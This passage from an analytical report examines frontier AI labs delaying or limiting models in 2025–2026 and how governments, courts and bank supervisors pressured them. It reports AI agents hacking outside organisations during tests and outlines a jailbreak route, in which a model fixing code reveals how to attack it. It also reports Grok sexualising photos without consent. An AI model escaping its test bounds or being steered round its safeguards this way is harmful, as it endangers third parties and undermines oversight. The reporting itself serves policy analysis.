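News reports disagreed about what Anthropic announced on 30 November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. But Amodei wrote in his essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. All the Claude models already on the market remained available, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

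A delay at this stage will presumably postpone the release, but the essay contains no promise of a later release date, and Anthropic could recover some of the time by shortening a later stage. The start of training is also much harder for outsiders to observe than a product launch, although Anthropic's embedded evaluators might be able to confirm it.

Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to Rojas, Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other safety projects. They came from the teams that work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models, so the company slowed the work in which it most needed to stay ahead. The transfer makes the delay more believable, because a company that wanted only publicity could have announced a later date without moving its engineers.

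Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Delaying one model should reduce revenue by less than the estimated 16% from delaying every model, but a rival could still overtake Anthropic in that time.

Anthropic could withstand the November delay better than most companies because it had just raised a record sum from investors and was arguably in the lead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) made that point in September about Amodei's first essay on pacing, which called for a slower industry while Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. A slowdown across the industry benefits the leader by preserving its lead. That objection is weaker against the November delay, which applied only to Anthropic and gave its rivals a chance to catch up.

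After the February rewrite, Anthropic's written policy did not require the delay either. Amodei presented the decision as a higher standard the company had chosen for itself. The case is therefore good evidence that a company can slow down without being obliged to, but it does not show that the company would have met such an obligation if slowing down had cost more.

Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced into a decision in ways that outsiders can't easily see. The cases so far fit Mowshowitz's description better than Amodei's.

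### When companies held back

The decisions to withdraw, limit or delay a model have more in common than their official reasons suggest.

| Decision | How long | What customers could still buy | Visible trouble beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | For good | The previous version | Yes, from the update itself |
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About two months, until Fable 5 | Weaker Claude models | No |
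| OpenAI slows Astra, August 2026 | About four weeks | Earlier OpenAI models | Yes, from other models |
| Both companies pause some training, summer 2026 | Two weeks at OpenAI, several at Anthropic | Everything already released | Yes |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | For good | GPT-6 Astra | Yes, from other models |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Everything already released | Yes, but months earlier |

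In every case, the companies protected their existing income. None of them withdrew an established model and left its customers with something much worse. They gave up an update or a successor, or accepted a delay, all of which are easier than losing sales to people who already depend on a product. When the loss was permanent, as with the GPT-4o update and GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had a close substitute on sale.

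The temporary delays were also short, with the longest lasting about two months. That is less than the usual gap between the American frontier companies, which Amodei estimates at a few months. These delays resemble the limited caution of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, and they don't show that a company would wait six months or a year if its safeguards needed that long.

Companies sometimes held models back even when doing so could hurt their business. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview widely in April at a high price, and OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra. The November delay risked a lead that Anthropic's investors were paying for, even though its share price rose on the news.

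The visibility of a harm explains how quickly a company responds better than whether it responds. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days because the fault appeared in ordinary conversations that users could post online. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training after real intrusions. But Anthropic limited Mythos Preview before anyone had used it in a known attack, and OpenAI slowed Astra because of a possible danger. In both cases the danger was a cyberattack, which a company can measure in a test and easily explain to the public. None of these decisions addressed a harm that builds up slowly, such as the attachment to warm models that Kirk and colleagues measured. OpenAI acted on GPT-4o's flattery only after it became obvious enough to embarrass the company.

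Outside attention clearly affected how open the companies were. Anthropic stopped hiding Fable 5's downgrades within a day of the complaints, and Google published its safety report after reporters and researchers asked for it. The US government also intervened over Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which gave both companies another reason to expect questions. The evidence that attention changed the underlying decisions is weaker. Anthropic kept the downgrades, and OpenAI released Astra over a senator's objection. Amodei believes some of the pressure towards caution comes from recruitment. When new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, he says, those companies become interested in the practice too. If he is right, a company gains from restraint only when potential recruits know about it, so it has a motive to make its restraint public.

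Within a few months in 2026, the models became much more dangerous, outsiders began to watch more closely, and both leading companies prepared to list their shares. Any of these changes could explain why there are more cases of restraint in 2026 than in 2025, which complicates all these comparisons.

### What a handful of cases can't prove

The cases in this section are a biased sample because they are the ones that became public. A company has more reason to announce that it held a model back than that it ignored a warning. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company makes 20 difficult release decisions and holds back in 5 of them. It publicises all 5, but outsiders learn of only 2 of the 15 cases in which it went ahead. The company would appear to have held back in 71% of cases (5 of 7), when the true figure was 25%.

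The bias can also run the other way, because the public rarely hears about an unsafe model that a company quietly drops during development, while a release that goes wrong makes the news. OpenAI might have abandoned several models like GPT-6.1 Astra that nobody had heard of because it had not yet scheduled their launch. Nobody outside the companies knows which bias is larger.

Results are a poor guide to whether a decision was good. If GPT-6 Astra never contributes to a serious attack, OpenAI may have judged its safeguards correctly, or it may have been lucky. A release with a 5% chance of causing a disaster will cause none 19 times out of 20, so a few releases without a disaster aren't enough to tell a careful company from a reckless one. Decisions to hold a model back are also hard to judge by results, because nobody can observe the harm that Mythos Preview would have done if Anthropic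 had released it to everyone in April.

Nearly all the examples of restraint described here come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish more than most of their rivals. These examples don't show whether xAI, Meta or the Chinese developers also hold models back, and those companies may have done so without disclosing it.

A complete list of release decisions would be far more informative than a few more case histories. OpenAI's safety group already makes recommendations that management can reject. If the company published how often management rejected them, and how long before or after a rival's launch each decision came, outsiders could begin to measure how much commercial pressure matters. Embedded evaluators could keep such a record at every frontier company without revealing the models' secrets.

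## What governments have done after a release

Government officials can sometimes force a company to hand over private records. Their actions also have dates, so readers can check whether a company changed its behavior before or after officials intervened.

| Action | Trigger | Legal power | Timing | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several countries act against Grok, January 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | Mostly online safety and criminal law | Within about two weeks of the first complaints | Limited the image tool to subscribers, then barred some edits for everyone |
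| US cuts off foreign access to Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A reported way around its safeguards | Probably export control law | Three days after release, lifted after 18 days | Shut the model off for everyone, then restored it |
| US asks OpenAI to stagger GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Fear of misuse in cyberattacks | None, as it was a request | Before release | Planned to start with a short list of partners |
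| EU questions OpenAI and Anthropic, from July 2026 | Models hacked outside organisations during tests | The EU's AI Act | Formal investigations expected about five months after the first disclosure | Supplied documents |

### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, says a company's basic duties are to document the model, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

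Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", have additional duties. The law's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires them to test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. These risks include loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to a Commission statement quoted by Fortune (2026). The law also requires developers to report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity.

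These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and evaluate a model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows its evaluators to ask for the model's weights and for all the access that employees have. They can also make the company switch off any logging of their activity.

If an evaluation raises serious concern, the European Commission can ask the company to reduce the risk. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the Commission's *Article 93*. When a company offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. The White House Accord has no such way to make a promise binding.

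Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the Commission's AI Office can't restrict a model's sale and that its strongest power is to impose fines. The legal text contradicts the first claim. Even before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can order urgent interim measures that keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company broke the law. Ordinarily, it "may request" a withdrawal and can fine a company that refuses, so Scannell is closer to the truth in those cases. He also doubted that a ban would matter if people could still find the model on the internet, which is a strong objection for open-weight models.

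The AI Office prefers to start with technical dialogues with companies, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls the "first tool of choice". The office also has few staff for the job. Pisonero Hernández reported before the new enforcement powers took effect that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety.

The prospect of enforcement may already have had some effect. Anthropic at first turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to the privacy association IAPP, a Commission spokesperson then said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August. Anthropic agreed in June to share the model, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*, about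 two months before anyone could compel it to.

### Whether the AI Act covers models still in testing

The first major test of these powers came in summer 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside organisations during security tests. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, Reuters reported (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. According to *EU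 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

The Act may not cover these cases, because it exempts research, testing and development of models that a company has not yet put on the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but neither company had meant to test its models on real organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape.

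There are at least two ways around the exemption. The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as putting it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give companies enough legal certainty. He thought the law would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover such cases.

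The second way is through Article 55, which requires companies to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument is strongest if the company later sells the model, because the Act then clearly applies. It is much weaker for a model that never leaves the company, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

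Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act shouldn't leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. That is a good argument about what the law should do, but judges will have to apply the exemption as written. If they read it broadly, a company would have more legal duties for selling a well-guarded model than for using a stronger one in-house.

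Even a broad exemption might not end the matter. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information or giving misleading answers. The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. In early September MLex reported another incident in which OpenAI's models had targeted a German website, which would make a link to the EU easier to show.

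### What the June 2026 order asks of American companies

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development*, an AFP article published by Channels TV, makes the order sound stronger than it is by saying that it allows the government 30 days to review the most powerful models before release.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* makes government access to models voluntary. It gave officials 60 days to design a framework through which developers could choose to give the government a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, rather than before general release. The framework covers only models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold, as judged by the director of the National Security Agency, so a model that was dangerous only because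 of its biological capabilities would not qualify.

Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May. He postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The earlier version would reportedly have given the government 90 days for its review (TechTarget, *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs*). If both reports are right, the industry got the review period cut by two thirds before any company had to decide whether to take part.

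The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. That wording limits only the new framework, so officials keep their powers under other laws. They used one of those powers ten days later.

### How Claude Fable 5 went off the market and came back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On the afternoon of 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Miami Herald, *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*). Citing national security, Lutnick told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

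Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to the new models, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Its other models stayed on sale.

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis at the time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can send a company a private letter saying that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China, but applying one to every foreigner in the world was new.

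The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Mowshowitz's *AI #173* (2026) reports that Amazon had told the government about it. Fable 5 would have refused a direct request to hack a server, but a user could give it some code, ask it to fix the faults, and use the repairs to work out how to attack the original. Officials complained that when they called Amodei, he explained why he saw no need to act and did not shut the model down.

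The government said that Fable 5 could return once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. Mowshowitz thought a fix was impossible, because a model that can repair insecure code must be able to find what is wrong with it. He said that two models already on sale, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, easily found the weaknesses used in the demonstration. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. If the older models could find the same weaknesses, removing Fable 5 gave little protection against this method. Officials may still have worried about what a stronger model would find in other code.

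On 30 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Because the original order was private, it's hard to tell whether Anthropic met the government's demand or the government dropped it. Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to check users' identities, possibly to meet the demand. Mowshowitz took this as preparation for export controls.

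This is the clearest case of a government taking a frontier model off the market. It shows how quickly officials can act, but it is much weaker evidence that they can pick the right model. Export control law let them treat foreigners differently from Americans, although an American criminal could misuse the jailbreak just as easily. Just Security suggests that, without broader safety rules, a private order to one company may have been the Commerce Department's only tool. It also reports speculation that the government singled out Anthropic because of the company's earlier dispute with the military.

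Anthropic did not object to the government having a power to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

### The request over GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, the US government asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, in stages. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the model would go first to a short list of trusted partners and that the government would approve access customer by customer.

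The request came out of talks with two White House offices, those for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. Neither seems to have ordered anything. But OpenAI had just seen the government remove a competitor's best model from the market, so it had good reason to think that refusing might lead to an order. It also had a commercial reason to agree, since a staged release still brings in the largest customers, while a shutdown after launch cuts off every customer.

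By July, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the leading American models on sale, so the restricted period probably lasted only weeks. Officials had more influence over this launch than the June order's voluntary framework suggests, but there was no published standard the public could use to judge whether officials had approved the right customers.

### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on the risks of each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks.

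SB 53 does not require permission to release a model, and it defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so an agent that breaks into a company's computers without hurting anyone might not qualify on that basis. It could still qualify under another part of the definition, for example if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a much higher risk of catastrophe.

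SB 53 can make a company legally bound by the safety framework it writes for itself. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under the law, and there appears to be no public record of a penalty so far. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability High, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

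New York cannot enforce its RAISE Act until the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office to oversee them. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

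In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes both as transparency laws, which Anthropic supported because the dangers were not yet clear enough to justify stricter rules. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough, and proposes a system modelled on aviation regulation, with mandatory outside testing and a government power to block or reverse a release.

### Grok and the sexualised images

The most complete case of pressure after a release involves a harm that anyone could see. In late December 2025, xAI's social network X made it easy for users to edit posted photographs with the company's AI model, Grok. Many users asked Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000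 that appeared to show children.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 January | India gives X 72 hours to remove unlawful images and report what it has done |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 9 January | X limits Grok's image tool on the network to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opens a formal investigation |
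| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation; X says Grok will no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes |
| 16 January | The attorney general orders xAI to stop making and sharing such images |
| 23 January | Malaysia restores access, followed by Indonesia on 1 February |
| 26 January | The Commission opens formal proceedings against X |
| 3 February | French prosecutors search X's Paris offices; the UK's data protection regulator opens an investigation |

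xAI's first response kept the feature for the customers who paid for it. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Five days later X announced a restriction that covered subscribers too. By then two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had begun an investigation that could end in a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

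The order of events suggests that quick measures mattered more than heavy ones. The Commission's formal proceedings and the search in Paris came after xAI had changed the tool, so they can have influenced the change only if the company expected them. Indonesia and Malaysia cut off users' access immediately, and each restored it after X promised better safeguards. But public anger peaked in the same fortnight, and US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, so it isn't possible to say how much of the change came from the law.

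xAI's response was incomplete. In late January, Reuters reporters asked the Grok chatbot 43 times to sexualise photographs of people and told it that those people had not consented. It complied 29 times. Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing such images by then, which suggests that xAI dealt first with the images that everyone could see.

The early actions all relied on existing laws rather than a law about frontier models. The Commission used the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, and Ofcom used the Online Safety Act. Governments could act within days because these laws already applied to X and the victims were easy to identify. A regulator would see much less if a model helped someone plan a cyberattack.

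### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

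A court order to stop would avoid the main weakness of damages, which is that no company could pay for a catastrophe. But private parties who sue under California's unfair competition law must first show that they have already lost money or property because of the practice, and the harm these plaintiffs fear most hasn't happened. A judge may also hesitate to use an injunction to settle a question that Congress has left open.

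Even if the suit fails, it could make companies less open about the dangers of AI. When plaintiffs quote executives' warnings in court, company lawyers have a reason to advise executives to say less. The public would then learn less, since much of what outsiders know about these dangers comes from the companies.

### The largest fines compared with revenue

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $67.2 billion a year. The table shows the largest fine a company of that size could face under each law.

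| Law | Largest fine | Amount | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if higher | $2.0 billion | 11 days |
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | 6% of worldwide yearly turnover | $4.0 billion | 22 days |
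| Online Safety Act (UK) | 10% of worldwide revenue, or £18 million if higher | $6.7 billion | 37 days |

The last two laws apply to online services such as X, so they cover a model's developer only in some cases. The state penalties could add up over many violations, but even a hundred violations of SB 53 would cost Anthropic only about 13 hours of revenue.

The AI Act's limit on fines is also a smaller share of current sales for a company that is growing fast. The European Commission's *Article 101* bases the limit on turnover in the preceding financial year. If revenue grew by 45% every quarter, the previous year's total would be 23% of the current year's, and the largest fine would be 0.7% of current sales.

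Releasing every new model six weeks late could cost up to $2.6 billion in a single quarter, by the rough calculation from Anthropic's accounts. A company that considered only money might therefore prefer even a certain, maximum EU fine to the delay. Such a fine is far from certain, because the Commission must show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, give it at least 21 days to respond, and keep the fine proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice can then reduce or cancel the fine.

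Losing access to a market is a much bigger threat than a fine. For a hypothetical company that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a ban on all its models there would take about eight weeks to cost more than the largest AI Act fine. The Fable 5 order probably also cost Anthropic more than any penalty under state law would have. If the model would have brought in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue at the second-quarter rate, the 18 days without it cost about $230 million.

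### Whether such rules help large companies or China

Critics say that safety rules protect the companies that already lead the market. Unlike a small company, a large one can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over billions in sales. Some people in the industry and the White House accused Anthropic of using safety concerns as a pretext for slowing its rivals, according to the AFP article published by Channels TV.

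The usual reply, that the strictest duties apply only to the largest developers, is convincing for SB 53, which has a $500 million revenue threshold, but less so for the AI Act. Fines under the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, which makes a penalty that large unlikely, but the possibility might still worry a young company's investors. Private requests and orders could favour large companies more than either law does, since large companies have the staff and contacts to negotiate with the White House. Anthropic, for example, flew people to Washington within days of losing Fable 5.

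Amodei raised a different problem, that regulators often know too little about a new technology to write good rules for it. He proposed starting with disclosure and making the rules stricter as evidence came in. The Fable 5 dispute suggests the problem is still serious, because the company and the government could not agree on whether the model's behaviour was a fault.

Some object that any slowdown gives Chinese developers time to catch up. The strength of this objection depends on the rule. A 30-day review takes up a small part of a lead of several months, and a Chinese company that sells a model in Europe also has to follow the AI Act. A long compulsory pause in the United States alone would be much harder to defend against this objection. The Fable 5 order may have helped foreign competitors more than either kind of delay, because it stopped Anthropic from serving customers abroad, who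 could still buy from other companies.

Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, The Next Web reported. If the European Commission expects tariffs in return, it may hesitate to fine OpenAI or Anthropic, even if it has a strong case.

### Releases that the law may have prevented

Official records cover the models that governments acted against. But a law could also persuade a company to add safeguards before releasing a model, or never to release it, and neither decision would result in a fine or order. A lack of penalties under SB 53 therefore would not show whether the law had changed dozens of launches or none.

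Companies occasionally announce that a law has kept a product off a market. According to Mowshowitz, for example, Apple is withholding its new Siri from Europe because of the EU's competition rules. But companies have a motive to blame laws they dislike, and little reason to announce that they dropped a model because its safety tests would have looked bad to a regulator.

Researchers could look for evidence of deterrence in launch dates. If companies began releasing the same models later in Europe than in the United States after August 2026, enforcement would be a plausible cause. Researchers could also compare developers just above and just below SB 53's revenue threshold, though very few companies train frontier models and most of those are far above it. Neither comparison would detect a company that made one safer model for the whole world because of the strictest law it faced. That may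 be the most valuable effect a law could have, but regulators could find it only in the company's internal records of what it had planned to release.

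## Pressure from regulators and customers in finance, health, child safety and defence

Many officials who worry about frontier models have no authority over the companies that train them. A bank supervisor can order a bank to change how it works, and a health inspector can do the same to a hospital, but neither can order OpenAI or Anthropic to change a model. They can only push the bank or hospital to demand more from its AI suppliers. The pressure is more direct in child safety and defence, where families of young users sue AI companies and the Pentagon buys the models itself.

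### How a bank supervisor reaches an AI company

Suppose a large eurozone bank uses Claude to draft replies to its clients. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the bank and can put pressure on Anthropic only through it.

1. The ECB tells the bank what it expects. The chair of its supervisory board, Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, told bank chief executives in July that they remain fully accountable for risks from outsourced technology.
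2. The bank traces where it relies on Claude, including inside products from other suppliers, so that it can switch the model off and restart it safely. The ECB has asked eurozone banks to do this for all their AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks*.
3. The bank writes its requirements into the contract, as the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) obliges it to. A law firm's briefing, Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), lists terms on audits, notice of incidents, the return of data, subcontracting and the right to end the contract.
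4. Anthropic accepts the terms, bargains over them or refuses.
5. If Anthropic refuses, the bank has to buy from someone else or do without, and Anthropic loses the sale. If many banks want the same thing, Anthropic may find it cheaper to change the product for everyone than to argue with each of them.

The last two steps depend on how much Anthropic needs the bank. Anthropic says the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 all use Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* (2026). If each spent a hypothetical $200 million a year on it, together they would provide 3% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic could afford to lose any one of these banks, though a joint demand from all ten would matter.

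In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), trade groups wrote that banks' service providers were gaining market power. They asked US regulators to accommodate the practical limits banks face with dominant suppliers, including AI companies, according to the American Fintech Council (2026). The request is understandable, but granting it would weaken the pressure on suppliers, who have less reason to offer better terms if supervisors excuse banks for accepting poor ones.

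A bank's contract with an AI company also covers only the bank's own use of the model, not what the company sells to other people. Constantin reports that, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, a person in China probably used a Chinese-built AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. A South Korean bank could have negotiated excellent terms for its own use of Claude and still been hacked.

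Under a 2023 law, Britain's Treasury can designate a technology supplier as a "critical third party", which lets financial regulators oversee it directly instead of relying on contracts. A committee of MPs had asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The first four, announced in July, were all American cloud providers. Seers's *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* reports that Rohit Dhawan, a government adviser and head of AI at Lloyds Banking Group, suggested adding AI companies.

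Designation might still do little about misuse. In the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, Nikhil Rathi, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), justified the scheme on the grounds that one supplier's failure could spread through the financial system. Regulators trying to prevent that would care a great deal about whether Claude stays online and probably less about whether it helps someone attack a hospital.

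### What financial authorities did about Mythos

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest American banks in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted to be sure the banks knew about the model and were protecting their systems.

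Other authorities followed within days. The Bank of Canada met the country's main lenders on 10 April. ECB supervisors began collecting information to question banks, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026). Australia's markets regulator said it was also watching, according to The Next Web's *ASIC joins global regulators monitoring Anthropic’s Mythos AI for banking system risks* (2026). Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which brings together G20 finance ministries and central banks. Anthropic agreed to brief the board at his request, according to UC Today's *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Financial Security Fears*.

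On 29 April, Canada's banking regulator took the unusual step of naming a commercial product, Claude Mythos, in a warning to banks and insurers. It wrote that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*).

The European Systemic Risk Board's *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) explains that problem most clearly. It is a formal warning from the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system. Someone who finds a software flaw often gives the maker 90 days to repair it before making the flaw public. Human experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, but a frontier model can do it in minutes or hours. Frontier models also find many more flaws. A bank that receives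 dozens of urgent repairs at once has to choose between leaving itself exposed and installing the repairs without the usual tests, which risks an outage.

The board concluded in June that no fully effective protection existed yet. Two months earlier, an industry group convened by the Bank of England had declared British finance "prepared" after a single meeting, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The June warning is more believable because it explains how the defences could fail.

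Formal demands came more slowly than meetings. In May British authorities told firms to repair flaws faster, manage the risks from their suppliers and consider whether they had the right insurance. But the FCA's *Joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience* says these expectations were not new. In July the ECB gave banks until 31 October to submit action plans. It also postponed an annual questionnaire by five months so banks' technology staff could focus on the work. AFME, a trade body for European banks, wanted the ECB to relax a list of other supervisory demands for the same reason.

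American regulators were the first to call the banks in, but they put little in writing. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reports that they still had no formal expectations at the end of May. The OCC, which supervises national banks, left generative AI and AI agents out of its revised guidance on managing model risk, but planned to request information about them. By October the Federal Reserve and two other agencies were asking banks whether they used Chinese models, what limits they put on AI agents and how they would shut them down. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee thought other recent policies could hinder this oversight by making it harder for supervisors to criticise banks.

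Supervisors may also lack the experience to judge the answers. A survey described in Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* found that financial firms were adopting AI at more than twice the rate of the authorities that oversee them.

These measures placed a large burden on banks and very little on Anthropic. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, described a possible exception on 10 April, when he said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". His remark alone is weak evidence that officials influenced the decision, because Anthropic had announced the limit three days earlier. They may still have influenced it, since Anthropic had talked to them before the announcement. If they did, the government deserves some credit for the best-known case of a company limiting a model.

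### Banks that wanted the model

Banks mainly wanted Anthropic to give them access to its Mythos model so that they could find their own weaknesses before an attacker did. JPMorgan had access from the start. Bank of America was also testing the model, and Morgan Stanley's chief executive told analysts that the bank had permission to use it, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

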